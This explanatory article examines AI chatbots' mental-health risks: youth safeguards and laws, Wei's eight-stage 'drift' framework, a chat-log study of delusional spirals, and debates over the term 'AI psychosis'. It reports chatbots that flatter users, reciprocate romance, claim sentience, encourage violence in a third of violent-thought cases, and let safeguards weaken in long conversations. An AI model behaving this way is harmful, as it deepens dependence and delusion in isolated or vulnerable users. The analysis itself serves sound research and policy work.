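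Wei expects each of these safeguards to fail sometimes, and borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from patient safety, which uses several imperfect layers so that one catches what another misses. Common Sense Media instead recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, and the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan says the same in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025).

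A ban requires companies to know who is under 18, and Wei doubts that they can. A colleague in adolescent medicine had told Wei that age verification systems are not very reliable, and that the ones that work need biometric data such as facial recognition, which means collecting it from children. Brewster and colleagues found age checks on only 9 of their 25 chatbots, even though they counted typing in a date of birth as a check. Torous also objected that an age check restricts access to a product without fixing what is wrong with it.

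Wei still includes age checks as one of several safeguards, but the safeguards aren't independent. OpenAI's stricter rules on suicide, as Wei described them, apply to users it has identified as teenagers, so they don't cover a 14-year-old who passes for an adult. Limits that apply to everyone don't have this weakness. Parental controls need an interested parent. In a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026), more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

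Most of these safeguards are also aimed at crises. A chatbot could refuse every question about suicide methods and promptly show a crisis line, yet still talk to a lonely teenager for five hours a night. Parental controls might catch that. Robb and Mann go further than Wei by asking companies to build in usage limits and breaks for heavy users who show signs of distress.

Companies and lawmakers have adopted parts of this list. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and, according to Wei, stopped users it identifies as teenagers from getting around its suicide rules by claiming to be writing fiction. Character.AI, which had accepted users from the age of 13, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. The same month, California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and regular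 reminders to minors that they are talking to an AI. Wei has less faith in these reminders than in any other measure. King also favored a California plan for parents to set a child's age on the phone or tablet. Some independent ratings already existed, as Common Sense Media had rated Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as "unacceptable" risks for minors before Wei testified. In Congress, Representative Houchin had introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission write guidance for families. In July 2026, RAND's researcher was still calling for rules to keep teenagers safe.

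## 2026: romantic attachment and Wei's account of drift in long conversations

At the hearing, Wei treated loneliness, dependence and blurred reality as separate risks. The preprint "Cascades of Drift: Mental Health Risks of Prolonged AI Conversations", dated February 18, 2026, describes them as stages that a person can pass through while talking to a chatbot for weeks or months. The definitions below follow Wei's summary in a March 30 *Psychology Today* column, which appears online as QOSHE's *When AI Feels Real* (2026), and the paraphrases of the preprint in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

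### Eight kinds of drift

| Order | Drift | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| First: the interaction | Conversational | The chatbot's replies become less coherent and keep boundaries less well |
| | Relational | The user treats the chatbot as a tool, then as a partner, then as an authority |
| | Temporal | The user loses track of time |
| Second: the user's mind | Identity | The user's sense of self comes to depend on the relationship |
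| | Reality testing | The user takes the chatbot's replies as confirmation and stops checking them elsewhere |
| | Epistemic | The user's way of judging what is true shifts |
| Third: decisions | Autonomy | The user's independent judgment wears away |
| | Moral | The user's sense of right and wrong shifts |

Wei's column doesn't define moral drift, so the last row is based on the term itself and its place among decisions. In *Introducing CAI Currents*, Essig and deCastro (2026) describe Anthropic research on something similar, in which conversations with a chatbot can move people's value judgments away from values they actually hold.

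Dan, an invented user, starts in January by using ChatGPT as a tool to help with a tax return. He mentions that the return is late because of his divorce, gets a kind reply, and comes back the next evening to talk about the divorce. By March the chatbot has become a partner. He has given it a name and says good night to it, often at three in the morning when he meant to stop at eleven. The conversation has become so long that the chatbot no longer suggests he talk to anyone else. Dan starts to think of himself as the man it describes, wiser than the people around him. When it tells him that his brother is jealous, he counts that as evidence, and when a friend disagrees, he trusts the friend less. By summer he treats the chatbot as an authority, asking it whether to cut off his brother. He does what it recommends and feels he has done nothing wrong.

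Real cases probably don't follow this order neatly, and Wei's column gives no data on whether they do. Someone who is already losing touch with reality might bring a false belief to the first conversation. Conversational drift is a fault in the software, which a company could in principle fix, while the other seven drifts are changes in a person.

The middle of Dan's story is the most relevant part for emotional dependence. By March he relies on the chatbot, although he has not yet believed anything false or made a bad decision, and he could stay at that stage for years. Scott, the married man with the ChatGPT girlfriend, seems to have stayed there for three years.

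### The chat logs in "When AI Feels Real"

The March column applies the framework to a study by Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project, a support organization, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

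The researchers wrote 28 codes for message content, such as romantic interest or a claim to be sentient (conscious or able to feel). They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply the codes and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. Gemini's coding matched the human majority 78% of the time overall. It matched on 19 of 20 messages for the chatbot's romantic interest, 19 of 20 for the chatbot's claims of sentience, and 16 of 20 for users' romantic interest.

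All 19 logs contained romantic messages, and 15 of the users sent at least five. In all but one log the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. Wei reports three findings that link the two:

- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages.
- It was also nearly four times more likely to claim or imply sentience.
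- Romantic messages from either side predicted conversations about twice as long.

Wei takes these figures correctly from the paper. (A figure on violence is wrong, though the mistake began with the researchers. Wei writes that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of the cases where users expressed violent thoughts. The paper gives that number in one place, but elsewhere makes clear that 17% is how often the chatbots *discouraged* violence. They encouraged it in a third of cases.)

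### What "7.4 times" means

The 7.4 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chatbot said something romantic in 10 of every 100 three-message stretches (an invented base rate), the odds would be 10 to 90. Multiplying them by 7.4 gives 74 to 90, a probability of 45%. A reader who took "7.4 times more likely" literally would expect 74%.

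The same goes for the claims of sentience. Applying Moore and colleagues' base-rate formula to their published counts gives at least a one-in-three chance of such a claim in any three messages. A literal fourfold rise would put that chance above 100%.

A more serious problem with the link between romance and sentience is that the codes overlap. The instructions for coding a claim of sentience include statements of emotion and give "I love you" as an example, so a chatbot that answers a declaration of love with "I love you too" is coded for both. Some of the fourfold increase comes from the definitions, and the paper doesn't show how much.

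The finding on length has a different weakness. Moore and colleagues compared how many messages followed romantic and non-romantic messages at the same relative point in a conversation, but they pooled all the users. If people who flirt with a chatbot also have long conversations with it about other subjects, romantic messages will come before long stretches of talk even if romance doesn't lengthen conversations. One user supplied 31% of all the messages, so that person's habits could greatly affect the result.

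### Does attachment change what people perceive?

Wei interprets the study to mean that "attachment reorganizes perception". As the bond deepens, the user's judgment weakens, and the user comes to experience the chatbot as sentient and treat what it says as confirmation. In the framework's terms, relational drift leads to reality-testing drift.

Some of the cases look much like this. One user asked for career advice, began using the chatbot to process most of life, and eventually planned a wedding with a character it was playing. Another was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters. A third declared love for the chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, and died by suicide during a conversation with it. After reading the logs, Moore and colleagues judged that beliefs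 about the chatbot's sentience and the bond with it came before many of the other delusions.

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist who studies such cases, found similar themes. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, people in these spirals often believe that they have had a revelation about reality, that the AI is sentient or divine, or that they have a romantic or other bond with it. Morrin's cases may overlap with Moore's, because Morrin's team drew on news reports and some of Moore's participants had been in the news.

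The message counts support Wei's account less well. After users expressed romantic interest, the odds that they would voice a delusion in the next three messages were 0.4 times the usual level. Wei doesn't mention this result. It fits the researchers' impression of two groups, one that formed platonic bonds with the chatbot and made fantastical discoveries with it, and one that engaged in romance and erotic roleplay. Three messages are too few to rule out a slow change over months, but the result gives no sign that delusions become more likely soon after users express romantic interest.

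The order could also be reversed, since someone who already thinks a chatbot is conscious has more reason to fall in love with it. When users treated the chatbot as a person, the odds of a romantic reply rose by 50 percent. Long conversations may also produce romance, because people tend to confide more as a conversation goes on and the chatbot's safeguards can weaken. Moore and colleagues say romance and claims of sentience "could promote or result from" overuse.

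The biggest limitation is the choice of participants. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no comparison group of ordinary users. Someone attached but not deluded, like Scott, could not have been in the study. The study can show that romance and belief in sentience often occur together among people who came to harm, but not how often attachment leads to delusion or harm.

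Wei grants much of this in the column, calling the study an early signal from a small, self-selected sample and saying that nobody has established that chatbots cause delusions. Wei is less careful in saying that a lifelike relationship "creates the groundwork" for experiencing a chatbot as sentient. That claim is plausible and consistent with the three cases, but it remains a hypothesis.

### GPT-4o and its successors

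About 80% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which Wei describes as an older model known to be more sycophantic, and another 12% were with GPT-5. Both are general-purpose models, so the study supports Wei's statement to Congress that immersive use of an ordinary chatbot can carry the same risks as using a companion chatbot.

It is unclear whether newer models are safer in this respect. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) recount that OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier again within weeks in response to complaints about it, which King had mentioned at the hearing. Tom's Guide's *AI isn’t gaining consciousness — it’s just gaslighting you* reports that current models can remember earlier conversations, continue one for thousands of messages and still reinforce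 unusual ideas. These abilities make the long relationships in Wei's framework easier to sustain. But neither source measures how often the newer models profess love or claim to be conscious, so the romance figures may mostly describe GPT-4o.

### "AI psychosis" and existential drift

Wei put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks in the headline of the July 2025 column. In March 2026, Wei still presented it as the media's name for delusions that can emerge during long chatbot use, but used "AI Delusions" in the headline. Moore and colleagues also prefer that term because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

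Nielsen and Osler, who work in philosophy and psychopathology, object to the label more strongly and list Wei's July column among the media pieces that use it. They argue the label groups people who have different conditions, and may need different treatment, with some who aren't ill at all. They also doubt the phenomenon is new. In 1810 a patient, James Tilly Matthews, believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

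This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Wei, who doesn't propose a diagnosis. Nielsen and Osler's worry about stigma is more relevant. People in love with a chatbot may hide it from their families and doctors for fear of being called psychotic, and a headline in *Psychology Today* could add to that fear even with the term in quotation marks. Nielsen and Osler compare such attachments to grief for a character in a film, which people don't treat as an illness. The one use they see for the term is putting pressure on companies.

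They disagree with Wei more deeply about reality testing. The phrase suggests a faculty for checking one's thoughts against the world, which either works or fails. Nielsen and Osler think that in psychosis a person loses their footing in the world that other people share, and that this goes deeper than a failure to check. They propose the term "existential drift" for a gradual shift in what feels real and ordinary, which need not involve psychosis or even a false belief. (They build on "epistemic drift", a term they credit to Morrin and colleagues, so that part of Wei's vocabulary has a parallel elsewhere.)

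Nielsen and Osler start by comparing a chatbot with a friend. A friend has a view of the world and sometimes resists yours, while a chatbot mostly affirms yours. Because the chatbot also feels like company, the user may not notice drifting away from everyone else. This explains how attachment could reorganize perception better than Wei's definition of reality-testing drift, which only concerns how a user treats the chatbot's replies. But it is just as untested, and they call it speculative. They agree with Wei that the people at risk are those who are isolated or already unwell. A chatbot can matter far more to them than to most people, for whom it is one voice among many.

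### How routine use becomes a relationship

In Wei's account, drift requires prolonged conversations and some vulnerability in the user. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that ordinary use is enough. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, and gets a sympathetic answer. This makes the person more likely to turn to AI the next time and less likely to turn to a friend. The shift from practical help to emotional support is Wei's relational drift, which Wei also described in teenagers who begin with homework.

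Their main evidence is another result from Fang and colleagues' 28-day ChatGPT trial, which had mixed findings on loneliness. The researchers asked participants at the start and end of the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Free choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
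| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the trial is better evidence of cause than the chat logs. It suggests that about five minutes a day of personal conversation can change whom people say they would confide in. The personal-topic group scored lower on emotional dependence than the free-choice group, so the trial doesn't show that they became dependent, despite the paper's title. The researchers also didn't check whether participants went on to confide less in their friends.

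Over six months, Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started by using chatbots for tasks such as schoolwork or planning, and many had not noticed the shift to emotional support. One couldn't remember how it began and became aware of it only when wondering why a conversation was so upsetting.

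Vecchione and colleagues call this "relational drift", a term from Wei's "Cascades of Drift", and also use five of the other drifts she describes. The study therefore illustrates her framework more than it tests it. The participants were also already regular users when the study began, so its account of the early stages relies on their memories.

One participant fits Wei's account of attachment well, but not its step from attachment to distorted perception. He had stopped therapy partly because of the cost, built a romantic companion in ChatGPT and talked to it for hours. He told it, "I know you're not real, but I really, really wish you were here", but his heart rate still went up when they talked. When he cut back, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and called it an addiction. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he felt the company had "lobotomized" his companion. He was emotionally dependent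 by any ordinary standard, yet he never mistook the chatbot for a person. Vecchione and colleagues connect such losses with Wei's concept of identity drift, though grief over a companion doesn't by itself show that someone's sense of self has changed.

The study differs from Wei mainly on why people keep using chatbots. Wei emphasizes the chatbot's behavior and the user's vulnerability. Vecchione and colleagues also blame design, but give as much weight to the lack of other help. Participants described waiting lists, lost insurance and not wanting to burden their friends. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate from the online service BetterHelp. Some people who seem overreliant may be using the only support they can get, and Wei's warning signs would not distinguish them from people who are overreliant.

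Shi and colleagues want chatbots to notify users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. Many people miss this change, so the notice would give them new information, unlike the reminders that Wei doubts. But Vecchione and colleagues found that people who did notice the change rarely stopped, often because they had no better alternative.
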